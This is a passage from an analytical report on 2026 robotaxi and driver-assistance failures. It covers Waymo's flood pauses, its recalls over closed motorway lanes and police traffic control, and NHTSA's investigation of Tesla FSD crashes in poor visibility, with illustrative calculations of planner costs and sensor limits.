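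San Antonio's place on the list is confusing because Waymo's service there had already been paused in April. Texas Public Radio reported in mid-May that Waymo expected to resume that week, but later in the month The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described San Antonio operations as still paused. The May announcement may have extended the April pause or ended a brief return to service.

CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that Waymo withdrew all 3,791 of its vehicles nationwide after the Atlanta flood. This seems to confuse the recall with the pauses. The figure of 3,791 comes from the recall report, which Waymo submitted before the Atlanta flood, and the recall left the cars in service under tighter limits. AccuWeather reported that Waymo continued to operate normally outside the six cities.

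### The return to San Antonio and the missing final remedy

Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio again in September, after its cars had driven there without customers for a few weeks. According to CultureMap San Antonio, the company had adjusted its alerts to react faster to changing weather and updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route. In October it opened the service to everyone in the city (KSAT, *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio*, 2026). By then the company said it had fixed the problems (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026*, 2026).

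These public descriptions only partly match the recalled defect. KSAT mentions the ability to detect floodwater, but the car in April had detected the water. Better detection might help in a case like Knudsen's, or give a car more time to turn round. But to correct the defect Waymo reported, the software must also make the car stop or take another route once it has detected water it might not be able to cross. Adjusting the route could include this, but the phrase is too vague to tell.

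In its letter of 11 May, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not described the recall remedy and required it to do so in an amended report, which could settle the question. No such report appears to have become public by early December 2026. Waymo did publish a description of the software changes for its separate recall over motorway construction zones, so it was able to provide one when a remedy was ready.

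The report may be missing because Waymo has installed a complete repair but not yet updated the public file, or because it regards the September changes as one stage of a longer repair. Until Waymo files a description, outsiders cannot tell which cars have new software, whether that software changes how the cars respond on faster roads, or whether the interim restrictions still apply. In its letter, NHTSA also calls for eight quarterly status reports followed by three annual ones.

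### San Francisco, 18 November

Waymo had paused service in San Francisco because of rain before. On 25 December 2025, days after the blackout, it stopped its cars there in response to an official flash flood warning, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported. Service soon resumed.

A storm on 18 November 2026 dropped 2.31 inches of rain on central San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly as much as the city normally gets in all of November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo said it had monitored the storm for hours beforehand, reduced the number of cars on the road and stayed in contact with emergency agencies. Even so, at least five of its cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Mayor Daniel Lurie. The company suspended service shortly after 11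 am and resumed the next day.

One of the cars stopped at Oak and Cole Streets, beside the Panhandle park, in the lane with the shallowest water. It blocked the easiest way past the flood. Another was disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), citing a local news site, reports that the water was up to three feet deep in some parts of the city, which would be enough to float the car in the earlier example.

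A passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, told the San Francisco Chronicle that her car had stopped at the flooded junction of Fell Street and Masonic Avenue. Infobae's summary of her account says that Waymo's staff remotely manoeuvred the car into the right-hand lane after half an hour of failed attempts. She spent that time in the car, surrounded by water. Waymo says its remote assistants give advice and do not drive, so they may have suggested a path that the car then followed.

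Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. Judging Waymo's repair requires distinguishing a car that stalls after driving into deep water, which resembles the earlier failures, from one that stops before entering, which avoids them but may obstruct other traffic. The car at Oak and Cole may have stopped before entering, since other vehicles could use its lane. The one on Bayshore Boulevard seems more likely to have stalled in the water.

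If Waymo's software update made cars more likely to stop at water, blocked streets would be a predictable side effect. This is a guess, because Waymo has not published what each car detected or why it stopped. No car is known to have been swept away in San Francisco, but the floods there may not have had a current as strong as the one in San Antonio.

The smaller fleet probably reduced the number of stranded cars. If 1% of the cars on the road got stuck, five would be stranded in a fleet of 500 and ten in a fleet of 1,000. But reducing the fleet does not help a car that reaches a flooded junction, and on Oak Street one car in the wrong lane blocked the best route through the water.

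### A pause before the next storm

Four days later, on Sunday 22 November, Waymo announced that it would suspend its Bay Area service from 4 am the next day. Forecasters expected severe storms to coincide with king tides, the highest tides of the year, and officials had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel. Waymo called its decision proactive, according to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Lurie said the city had been discussing the forecast with Waymo for several days, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

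| Event | Rain | When Waymo paused local service | Effect on its cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 20 April | 4.42 inches in the day | After the failure | One swept into a creek |
| Atlanta, 20 May | More than 2 inches during the rush hour | After the failure | One recovered, a handful delayed |
| San Francisco, 18 November | 2.31 inches in the day | After the failure, having already reduced the fleet | At least five stuck |
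| San Francisco, 23 November | Storms forecast for the week | Before the storms | Service withdrawn in advance |

Total rainfall is a poor predictor of how many cars get stuck. San Antonio had almost twice as much rain as San Francisco, but fewer cars are known to have got stuck there, partly because Waymo had only a few dozen in the city. How fast the rain falls and how well the streets drain also matter, so an operator that set the same daily rainfall limit for every city would pause service too often in some and too late in others.

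A rainfall limit also fails to cover king tides, which can flood low streets with seawater on a dry day. King tides are much easier to plan for than flash floods because their height and timing are predictable years ahead, although wind and rain can raise the water further. An operator can combine tide predictions with a map of street heights and keep its cars off the lowest streets for a few hours around each high tide.

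Waymo chose a much broader restriction and imposed it early. The tides were due to peak on Tuesday and Wednesday, and Lurie advised residents to use Monday for errands and holiday travel. Waymo's cars were already off the road by Monday. This gave the company time to return them to its depots before any streets flooded, which it had not done on 18 November. Passengers lost the service in the week of Thanksgiving, when many people were travelling. Waymo gave no date for resuming it and said only that it would bring cars back gradually as the weather improved.

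## Closed motorway lanes and police traffic control, 2026

Roadworks and police operations temporarily change the rules for using a road. A row of cones can close a lane for one night, and a police officer's raised hand overrides a green light. A driver has to notice the temporary rule, put it ahead of the permanent one and keep following it until somebody lifts it. Waymo's cars made mistakes at each of these steps in 2026, which led to three recalls and a ban on its driverless cars on California's motorways.

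Waymo started offering motorway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. It added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Closed lanes are far more common than floods or blackouts. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* called motorway roadworks "a daily feature of American freeways" and argued that a service unable to detect them reliably was not ready to drive there. This is a fair objection to treating the failures as rare cases, although a particular arrangement of cones, signs and merging traffic may still be rare.

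### Thirteen entries in April and May

The first known cases were in Phoenix, where Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo told NHTSA in an amended recall report of 2 July that the cars had not recognised the signs. Its Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April, the day of the San Antonio flood, and restricted motorway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

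On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into motorway lanes where construction was under way.

Elliot Slade and his fiancée, travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco, were probably in one of the seven. In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, Slade described merging lanes and confused traffic as the car approached the roadworks. The car tried to merge, then entered the closed lane and accelerated to what he estimated was 70 mph. This lasted about 20 seconds, or nearly 0.4 miles at that speed.

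A highway patrol car gave chase, and Slade heard officers shouting at the Waymo to stop, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*. The Waymo eventually left the motorway and pulled over in a residential area, where a company representative spoke to the passengers for the first time. Slade estimated the speed himself, but it fits Waymo's recall report, which describes cars driving "at speed" through roadworks.

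Five of the six Phoenix events happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Waymo did not give exact locations, but the clusters suggest that several cars came to the same closure and made the same mistake. If so, the company could have prevented some entries by closing that stretch to its whole fleet as soon as the first car entered the closure.

The total of 13 is hard to interpret because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly. The cars would have failed at about one closure in 100 if they had passed 1,300 correctly, and at about one in 10,000 if they had passed 130,000.

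The Field Safety Committee restricted motorway driving again on 19 May. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided a week later to conduct a recall. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation driving system that could use motorways without a driver.

In June, Koopman wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the episode raised doubts about how Waymo checks its quick fixes. He also asked why the company had not treated those fixes as recalls from the start, since it later acknowledged that the problems were safety defects.

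The April fix may have worked as intended despite the Bay Area entries. In Phoenix the cars had missed signs at the ramps to planned roadworks, while in the Bay Area they passed between cones from a neighbouring lane. A better list of closed ramps could have prevented the first kind of entry but not the second. Even so, that would mean Waymo returned its cars to motorways after fixing only one way into a closed lane.

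### Failing to see a closure and failing to respect it

Waymo said its driving system entered the Bay Area roadworks because it failed to recognise them, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway, or both. The company did not report how many of the seven entries were due to each cause, or what the other hazards were.

Automated cars have difficulty recognising a closed lane because no single object defines one. One cone may have fallen off a lorry, but 20 cones in a slanting line mean that the lane is closing. The software has to infer the line from separate objects, some hidden behind other vehicles, while the painted markings and the map still show an open lane. Once the car is past the cones, the software can mistake the empty lane for an open one and speed up.

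A car can also recognise the closure and enter anyway. Many planning programs score each possible path by adding up its risks and inconveniences, then choose the path with the lowest score. Waymo has not published how its software weighs these risks, so the following case is invented.

A car is travelling at 65 mph beside a line of cones when it detects what may be a stopped vehicle ahead. It can brake in its lane, or steer through a gap between two cones into the closed lane, which looks empty. The planner gives a crash a cost of 1,000 and hard braking a cost of 5. It estimates a 2% chance of a crash if the car stays in its lane and 0.1% if it takes the gap. Let q be the probability the software assigns to the lane being closed, and W the cost of entering a closed lane. Then:

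Cost of staying = 0.02 × 1,000 + 5 = 25

Cost of the gap = 0.001 × 1,000 + qW = 1 + qW

The car takes the gap whenever qW is less than 24, which can happen in two ways:

| Software | q | W | Cost of staying | Cost of the gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the closure but gives it too little weight | 100% | 20 | 25 | 21 | Gap |
| Gives closures enough weight but barely recognises this one | 3% | 500 | 25 | 16 | Gap |
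| Recognises the closure and gives it enough weight | 90% | 500 | 25 | 451 | Stay |

If the sensors mistake a cloud of dust for a vehicle, the car leaves a safe lane for a dangerous one to avoid an obstacle that does not exist. The 0.1% crash risk in the closed lane also covers only what the car can detect. It would not include a worker standing behind a parked lorry, so W has to be large even when the lane looks empty.

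An extremely large W would also cause problems. With W at 500 and the closure certain, the car would stay in its lane unless the chance of a crash there was almost 50%. A human driver who saw a lorry overturning ahead would rightly steer through the cones into an empty lane at a much lower risk than that. The right weight depends on whether anyone is working in the closed lane, so no single fixed value suits every closure.

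In a system built largely on machine learning, engineers may not be able to set such a weight directly. The software learns its priorities from training examples, so changing one means retraining the system, which could also change its behaviour elsewhere, and then retesting it. Koopman asked whether a move to this kind of system might have made it harder for Waymo to get its fixes to work, but he did not claim to know.

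Conflicting priorities may also have caused other failures, such as the one in the San Antonio flood. In its recall over school buses (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), Waymo mentioned features designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles.

### The summer remedy

In its NHTSA report of 17 June, Waymo outlined the remedy only in general terms, as software improvements and "additional operational protocols". The July version listed the parts:

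- The software recognises motorway roadworks better.
- It gives roadworks more appropriate priority over other motorway hazards.
- The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a work zone.
- The car responds better to emergency vehicles when it detects that it may be in a work zone.
- Waymo identifies planned roadworks better and takes steps to keep its cars from entering them.
- Remote assistants can do more to help a car that has entered a work zone.

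In the invented case, better recognition raises q and the new priorities raise W. Lower speed also helps, because a car at 45 mph needs about 48% of the braking distance it needs at 65 mph and is therefore more likely to be able to stop behind the obstacle. If slowing down cut the chance of a crash from 2% to 0.4%, the penalty for staying would fall from 25 to 9. The car that estimates only a 3% chance of a closure would then stay in its lane, because the penalty for taking the gap would still be 16. This works only if the car starts to slow at an estimate that low, and such a car would often slow down unnecessarily on open motorways.

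Remote assistance can also achieve less at high speed. If an assistant needs ten seconds to understand the scene, a car travelling at 70 mph covers more than 1,000 feet in that time, compared with about 370 feet at 25 mph. For example, Slade said that he and his fiancée heard from Waymo only after the car had left the motorway.

Closure information can keep a car away from roadworks. Attack of the Fanboy quotes Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that transport agencies are already working to feed details of construction projects into data exchanges connected to vehicles. The data help with planned works like those in Phoenix, but they are less reliable when a crew puts out its cones half an hour early or closes a different lane from the one listed. They cannot include a closure that police improvise after a crash.

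Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, eight days after it decided on the recall, and started returning cars to motorways on 25 June. All of its driverless-capable cars had the update by 29 June. Waymo offered passengers motorway routes again from 29 July, first in Phoenix and through an "interest list" in its app, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported that, according to a spokesperson, cars in the Bay Area and Los Angeles would follow within days.

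### Eleven more entries in the autumn

The problem persisted despite the new software. Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which describes the company's filings with NHTSA. The Vietnamese newspaper report *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* adds that the cars had failed to correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles.

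The federal recall, numbered 26E086, and the California DMV's account overlap without matching exactly. The DMV mentioned two incidents and gave their dates to the Associated Press, as Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reported. Put together, the known events run as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents, according to the recall |
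| 5 November | Three Waymo cars enter an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A Waymo car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows its approved scope of operation to keep cars away from closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter roadworks marked with cones |
| 10 and 11 November | Waymo adds further restrictions |
| 11 November | The DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from California's motorways |
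| 19 November | Waymo files the recall |

Both of the DMV's incidents fall within the recall's first period. If Waymo counted each car separately, as it seems to have done for the spring recall, the Burlingame cars account for three of the eight incidents. The car on Interstate 280 is probably a fourth, because the recall includes lanes closed by patrol cars. That would leave at least four incidents in October or early November that the DMV did not publicly comment on.

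The three entries of 9 November are separate from the three near Burlingame. They were four days apart, and Waymo's change of scope came in between. The DMV's public statement did not mention the 9 November entries, but the DMV may have known of them, because its order two days later referred to "recurring incursions".

The clearest evidence about the interim restriction is that three Waymo cars entered a closed lane on 9 November, three days after the company had narrowed the scope to make this less likely. This type of restriction depends on knowing where the closures are. For example, if an operator's information covered 95% of the 200 closures in a region each night, its cars could still enter the other ten. A ban on all motorway driving does not depend on this information, and by 11 November Waymo had banned all 4,488 vehicles covered by the recall from motorways.

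These vehicles included cars with Waymo's newer, sixth-generation driving system, which the June recall had not covered. In November, Waymo also broadened its description of the defect from construction zones to any closed motorway lane, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A car could pass every roadworks test and still have the defect if it failed to recognise a lane closed by police.

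It is harder to tell whether the summer remedy made the cars safer. There were 13 known entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, a similar daily rate. But by autumn Waymo had added Austin to its motorway service and may have been driving many more motorway miles. If its cars were passing three times as many closures, the failure rate per closure would have fallen by more than two-thirds. Waymo has not published its motorway mileage or the number of closures its cars passed.

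### The traffic break on Interstate 280

A traffic break clears a stretch of motorway for a few minutes without cones. Patrol cars move in front of the traffic, often weaving across the lanes, and slow or stop it while a crew works on the empty road ahead. On 6 November, the California Highway Patrol was running one on northbound Interstate 280 for debris removal, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* instead mentions a construction vehicle and workers standing on the motorway. Both descriptions could be right if the workers were removing the debris.

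A driverless Waymo car approached the held traffic near John Daly Boulevard and tried to get around it. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video in which the car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved a cruiser into the gap. Rivers adds that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder. The Highway Patrol confirmed that several officers had used their vehicles to block the car, which then stayed back with the other traffic. The officers had no contact with Waymo.

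The video, which drew more than 3.3 million views, is weak evidence of the car's speed. Richman's *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic* reports that a copy posted on Reddit was labelled as sped up. The Highway Patrol's confirmation is better evidence than the video that the car tried to pass.

Most of the summer remedy could not have helped here. There were no cones to recognise, and no agency could have listed the closure in advance, because officers create a traffic break on the spot and the closed stretch moves with them. Waymo had improved how its cars responded to emergency vehicles when they detected that they might be in a work zone. A car that saw only slow patrol cars and an open road beyond them might not have detected a possible work zone.

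A planner that treats every vehicle as a separate obstacle would handle overtaking a slow patrol car through an open gap as normal driving. The software has to recognise that the patrol cars are acting together and that the gaps between them are closed too. Human drivers usually grasp this from the flashing lights and from the fact that nobody else is overtaking. Software could also use other drivers' behaviour, treating an empty road ahead as a reason for caution when every car in four lanes is holding back behind the police.

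Waymo's cars had misread police activity before. In December 2025, one drove through a standoff in Los Angeles while officers held a suspect at gunpoint, Police1 reported.

### California's order and Waymo's wider pause

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any motorway in the state. It had adopted rules in April that allow such targeted restrictions, so Waymo's service on ordinary streets could continue. The DMV said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered active work zones with workers, vehicles and equipment. The order became public six days later.

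The DMV also noted that the Burlingame entry had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to ABC Audio's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). This suggests that the regulator was responding to the failure of earlier measures as well as to that week's events.

The order has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. This requirement extends beyond cones and would cover the traffic break.

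Waymo went further than the order required, suspending motorway rides the same day in all five markets where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It continued to test on motorways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* treats such testing as possible only outside California. But Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) describes the order as applying to cars without a human driver, so supervised testing probably remained legal in California too.

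In its public reply, Waymo said the recent encounters on Route 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions" and called them "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The claim about collisions appears to be accurate and to hold for all 11 entries in the November recall. But this record, like that of the invented fleet that stopped safely at eight floods, is too short to be strong evidence. The chance of a collision could still be as high as 24% per entry.

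The word "isolated" is harder to defend, since Waymo itself reported 24 entries in two groups, several of them on the same day. The company's low overall crash rate does not settle the matter either, because its comparison with human drivers excludes motorways. The people most at risk in a closed lane are workers on foot, who have reason to believe that the cones will keep traffic out.

Neither restriction appears to have been lifted by early December. When Rivers wrote on 30 November, motorway trips were still suspended and Waymo was still working on a final remedy.

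### An officer hidden by traffic

The third recall, 26E087, also concerns people directing traffic, but at junctions rather than on motorways. Waymo filed it on 19 November together with the recall over closed lanes, and it also covers 4,488 vehicles. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the crash that led to it.

On 8 May, a Waymo car came to a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand, and stopped when one signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo says this is the only collision it has linked to the defect.

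As early as 2024, Waymo had described following a crossing guard's directions as a common situation for its cars, and in May the car recognised the officer's signal and obeyed it. The defect was that the software stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of sight. A hand signal may last only a second and still apply for the next minute, and the car cannot check it again as it can a traffic light.

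A car that remembers an officer's instruction also has to decide when to stop following it. Suppose an officer changes the signals at random, once every 30 seconds on average. Five seconds after a lorry hides the officer, the chance that there has been no new signal is e^(−5/30), or about 85%. After a minute it is 14%. If moving off wrongly is 200 times as bad as waiting needlessly, as in the flood example, a car told to stop should wait until the chance falls below about 0.5%, which would take two minutes and 40 seconds and hold up the traffic behind it.

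The car could ask a remote assistant for help sooner. The assistant sees the junction through the car's own cameras, so the lorry blocks their view too, but they can understand things about the situation that the car does not, for instance that an officer who was there ten seconds ago is almost certainly still there.

A better memory for instructions would have kept the car still in this case, but it would not correct the car's other mistake of treating the junction as clear when a large obstruction hid part of it. That mistake could cause the same kind of collision at a junction without an officer.

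Waymo started sending out a software update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. Accounts of the recall mention no restriction in the meantime. A restriction would have been hard to design, because police can start directing traffic at any junction after a crash or signal failure, but an operator could have avoided the streets around stadiums and other planned events, where police often direct traffic.

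The filing came 13 days after Waymo completed the update, partly because NHTSA and Waymo had been discussing how driverless cars should handle manual traffic control, according to AutoSpies. Koopman's question from June applies here too, because Waymo had treated the problem as serious enough to change the software on its whole fleet before it reported a defect. The update dealt specifically with officers directing traffic at junctions, and the car on Interstate 280 tried to drive round the Highway Patrol on the day Waymo finished installing it.

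## Fog, glare, dust and ice

In the junction crash of May 2026, passing traffic briefly hid one police officer. Fog, low sun or dust can hide everything ahead, and on ice a car may be unable to stop for something it detected in good time. The main American investigation of poor visibility concerns Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, a driver-assistance system in privately owned cars. It raises the question of how software can detect that its sensors no longer show the road properly.

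### Nine crashes with FSD engaged

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), it listed four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. Sun glare, fog and airborne dust were among the causes of the poor visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

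The fatal crash happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. Two vehicles had collided and blocked the left lane, and a Toyota had stopped at the scene, according to a police statement reported by KQED. A 2021 Tesla Model Y then hit the pedestrian. Police put the crash just after 5 pm on 27 November, close to sunset. NHTSA gives the date as 28 November, possibly because the time was recorded in Coordinated Universal Time, which is seven hours ahead of Arizona. The other three crashes happened between March and May 2024 and all involved Model 3 cars, according to Engadget's *Tesla's FSD is under federal investigation after four reduced-visibility crashes*.

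On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to its next stage, an engineering analysis, which Just Auto describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. NHTSA's closing summary for the first stage and opening summary for the second are both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
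| Vehicles | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9, with 6 more incidents under review |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Suspected defect | FSD does not react appropriately to poor visibility | FSD does not detect that its view has degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

Just Auto reports two injury crashes besides the fatal one, but Electrek (2026) reports one. NHTSA lists two "injury incidents" but only one injured person and one death, so the fatal crash is probably one of those two incidents.

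There may have been more than the nine known crashes among the 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate, because that would require knowing how far its customers have driven with FSD in fog, dust or glare.

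### Does the system notice, and does it warn in time?

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, this software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until just before impact. NHTSA found further crashes of the same kind in Tesla's answers to its questions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

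Poor visibility is dangerous because the software can report no vehicle both when the road is empty and when a vehicle is hidden. To tell the two apart, it needs a separate estimate of how far its sensors can see. A car with a detailed map could check how far away it detects mapped objects. If it usually detects a sign from 120 metres away but now doesn't detect it until 40 metres, something is probably blocking the view.

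Tesla began developing an update to its detection software on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several of them, it asks how long the software takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD switching itself off. It also asks which conditions the software cannot recognise.

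NHTSA also asked Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether it had studied the effect on safety. A quieter alert is easier to miss, but Tesla could have had a legitimate reason for the change, since drivers tend to ignore a warning that is usually wrong.

Suppose a car's view is dangerously degraded in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving. The software detects 95% of those minutes but gives a false alarm in 2% of the others. Over 100,000 minutes it would give 95 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones, so about one alert in 22 would be correct. An engineer could raise the threshold until the false alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, or about 100 false alarms. If that also reduced detection to 60%, drivers could trust the alerts more but would get no warning in 40 of the 100 dangerous minutes. NHTSA has asked Tesla for counts of correct,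 false and missed detections.

NHTSA has narrowed its description of the suspected defect since 2024. A car that cannot see far enough in fog, but recognises this and warns its driver early, might not count as defective under the 2026 description. The original wording would also have covered a car that recognised the fog and kept driving too fast. NHTSA has not entirely dropped the broader question, and has also asked how far FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight.

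### Tesla's position

Tesla's main answer is that FSD requires a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. On this view, the driver is responsible for seeing the fog and taking over. Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claimed eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. It settled a lawsuit over the Arizona crash and has said that it changed the cameras on older vehicles and is working with regulators, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

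The argument from driver responsibility depends on drivers knowing that they must decide where and in what weather to use the system. An operator makes that decision for its driverless taxis, but a Tesla owner makes it alone and may have to revise it mid-trip. In its first letter, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA wrote that drivers in the four crashes may not have known they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain.

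Some of Tesla's publicity makes that responsibility harder to understand. The July 2026 letter lists a company post stating that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". It also lists a reply by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who answered a post saying that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asked Tesla whether each statement was accurate and whether it implied more capability than FSD has. A footnote on Tesla's website explains that active supervision is required, but it is in smaller print than the phrase "Drives for You".

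Most of Tesla's detailed defence is secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company argued that publication would help competitors copy its technology and let "nefarious actors" damage its brand. NHTSA has no public version of one later response, according to its *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Companies often ask for confidentiality, and the request is not a sign that the answers are unfavourable. But outsiders cannot check the claim about photon-counting or the estimate that the update might have affected three crashes.

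Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the new letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon-counting, the nine crashes and driver alerts. The investigation was apparently still open in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it.

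### How weather affects each kind of sensor

Cameras record light that arrives from the scene, while lidar and radar send out their own signals and measure what comes back. The same weather therefore affects them in different ways:

| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog or fine dust | Distant objects fade into the background | Particles scatter the pulses in both directions and create false returns | Little effect |
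| Low sun | Bright areas can hide what is next to them | Sunlight adds background noise | Little effect |
| Spray from traffic | Drops blur the lens and the cloud hides the road | A cloud of spray can resemble a solid object | Some weakening |
| Falling snow | Flakes and covered markings hide the road | Flakes produce false points | Little effect from dry snow, more from wet |
| Dirt or ice on the sensor | Blocks part of the view | Blocks part of the view | A wet or icy layer can weaken the signal badly |

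In a simple model of fog, an object's contrast with its background falls exponentially with distance. Meteorologists commonly define visibility, V, as roughly the distance at which a dark object's contrast falls to 5%. At distance R, the remaining contrast is about e^(−3R/V), so in fog with 50 metres' visibility, an object 25 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast.

A lidar pulse passes through the fog twice, so the returning signal is about e^(−6R/V) of its strength in clear air, where R is the distance to the object and V is the visibility. When visibility is 50 metres, the signal falls to about 5% for an object 25 metres away and 0.25% for one 50 metres away. A sensitive detector may still register such a weak return from a reflective number plate, but it is more likely to miss a pedestrian in dark clothes. The formula is for uniform fog, and real fog is often patchy.

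Car radar does much better because its waves are about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, and pass through fog with little loss. Radar measures distance and speed well, but it captures too little detail to reliably separate a stopped car from a sign or bridge beside it. If engineers adjust the system so that the car brakes less often for bridges, it may also miss more stationary vehicles, such as those on Interstate 17.

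### The dispute over cameras alone

Supporters of camera-only driving point out that people drive with their eyes and that cameras provide far more detail than radar. Musk has also argued that extra sensors produce conflicting readings that the software has to choose between. This is a real engineering problem, because if radar detects an obstacle under a bridge but the cameras show a clear road, braking could cause a rear-end crash.

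Critics reply that cameras tend to fail together. Eight cameras do not help much if the fog is equally thick in front of all of them, whereas radar may still detect the vehicle ahead. How far a camera can see depends on the thickness of the fog, and one that can see 50 metres may be adequate at 25 mph. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* therefore overgeneralises when it calls Tesla's cars "essentially blind" in low visibility.

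A second sensor could catch some of the vehicles that the first misses. In a hypothetical fog where cameras miss one stopped vehicle in 50 and radar misses one in ten, both would miss it only once in 500 encounters if their failures were independent. But the car might also brake for every false radar detection. Whether radar is worth adding depends on how often each sensor is wrong, and carmakers rarely publish those figures.

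Photon-counting, in which software works from the sensor's raw data, could improve cameras without adding radar. Normal image processing compresses the range of brightness and can discard detail in the brightest and darkest areas. Working from the raw data may recover some of that detail, which could help with glare unless the light has already saturated the sensor. The benefit would be smaller in fog. Under the model above, a camera that could use 2% contrast instead of 5% would see only about 30% further. Mud on the lens would still block the camera's view.

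NHTSA has also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company submitted during the first stage. The agency considers it particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system and to changes in the degradation software. The title alone is weak evidence, because the document could describe crashes that radar would have prevented, or it could use the phrase ironically and argue the opposite.

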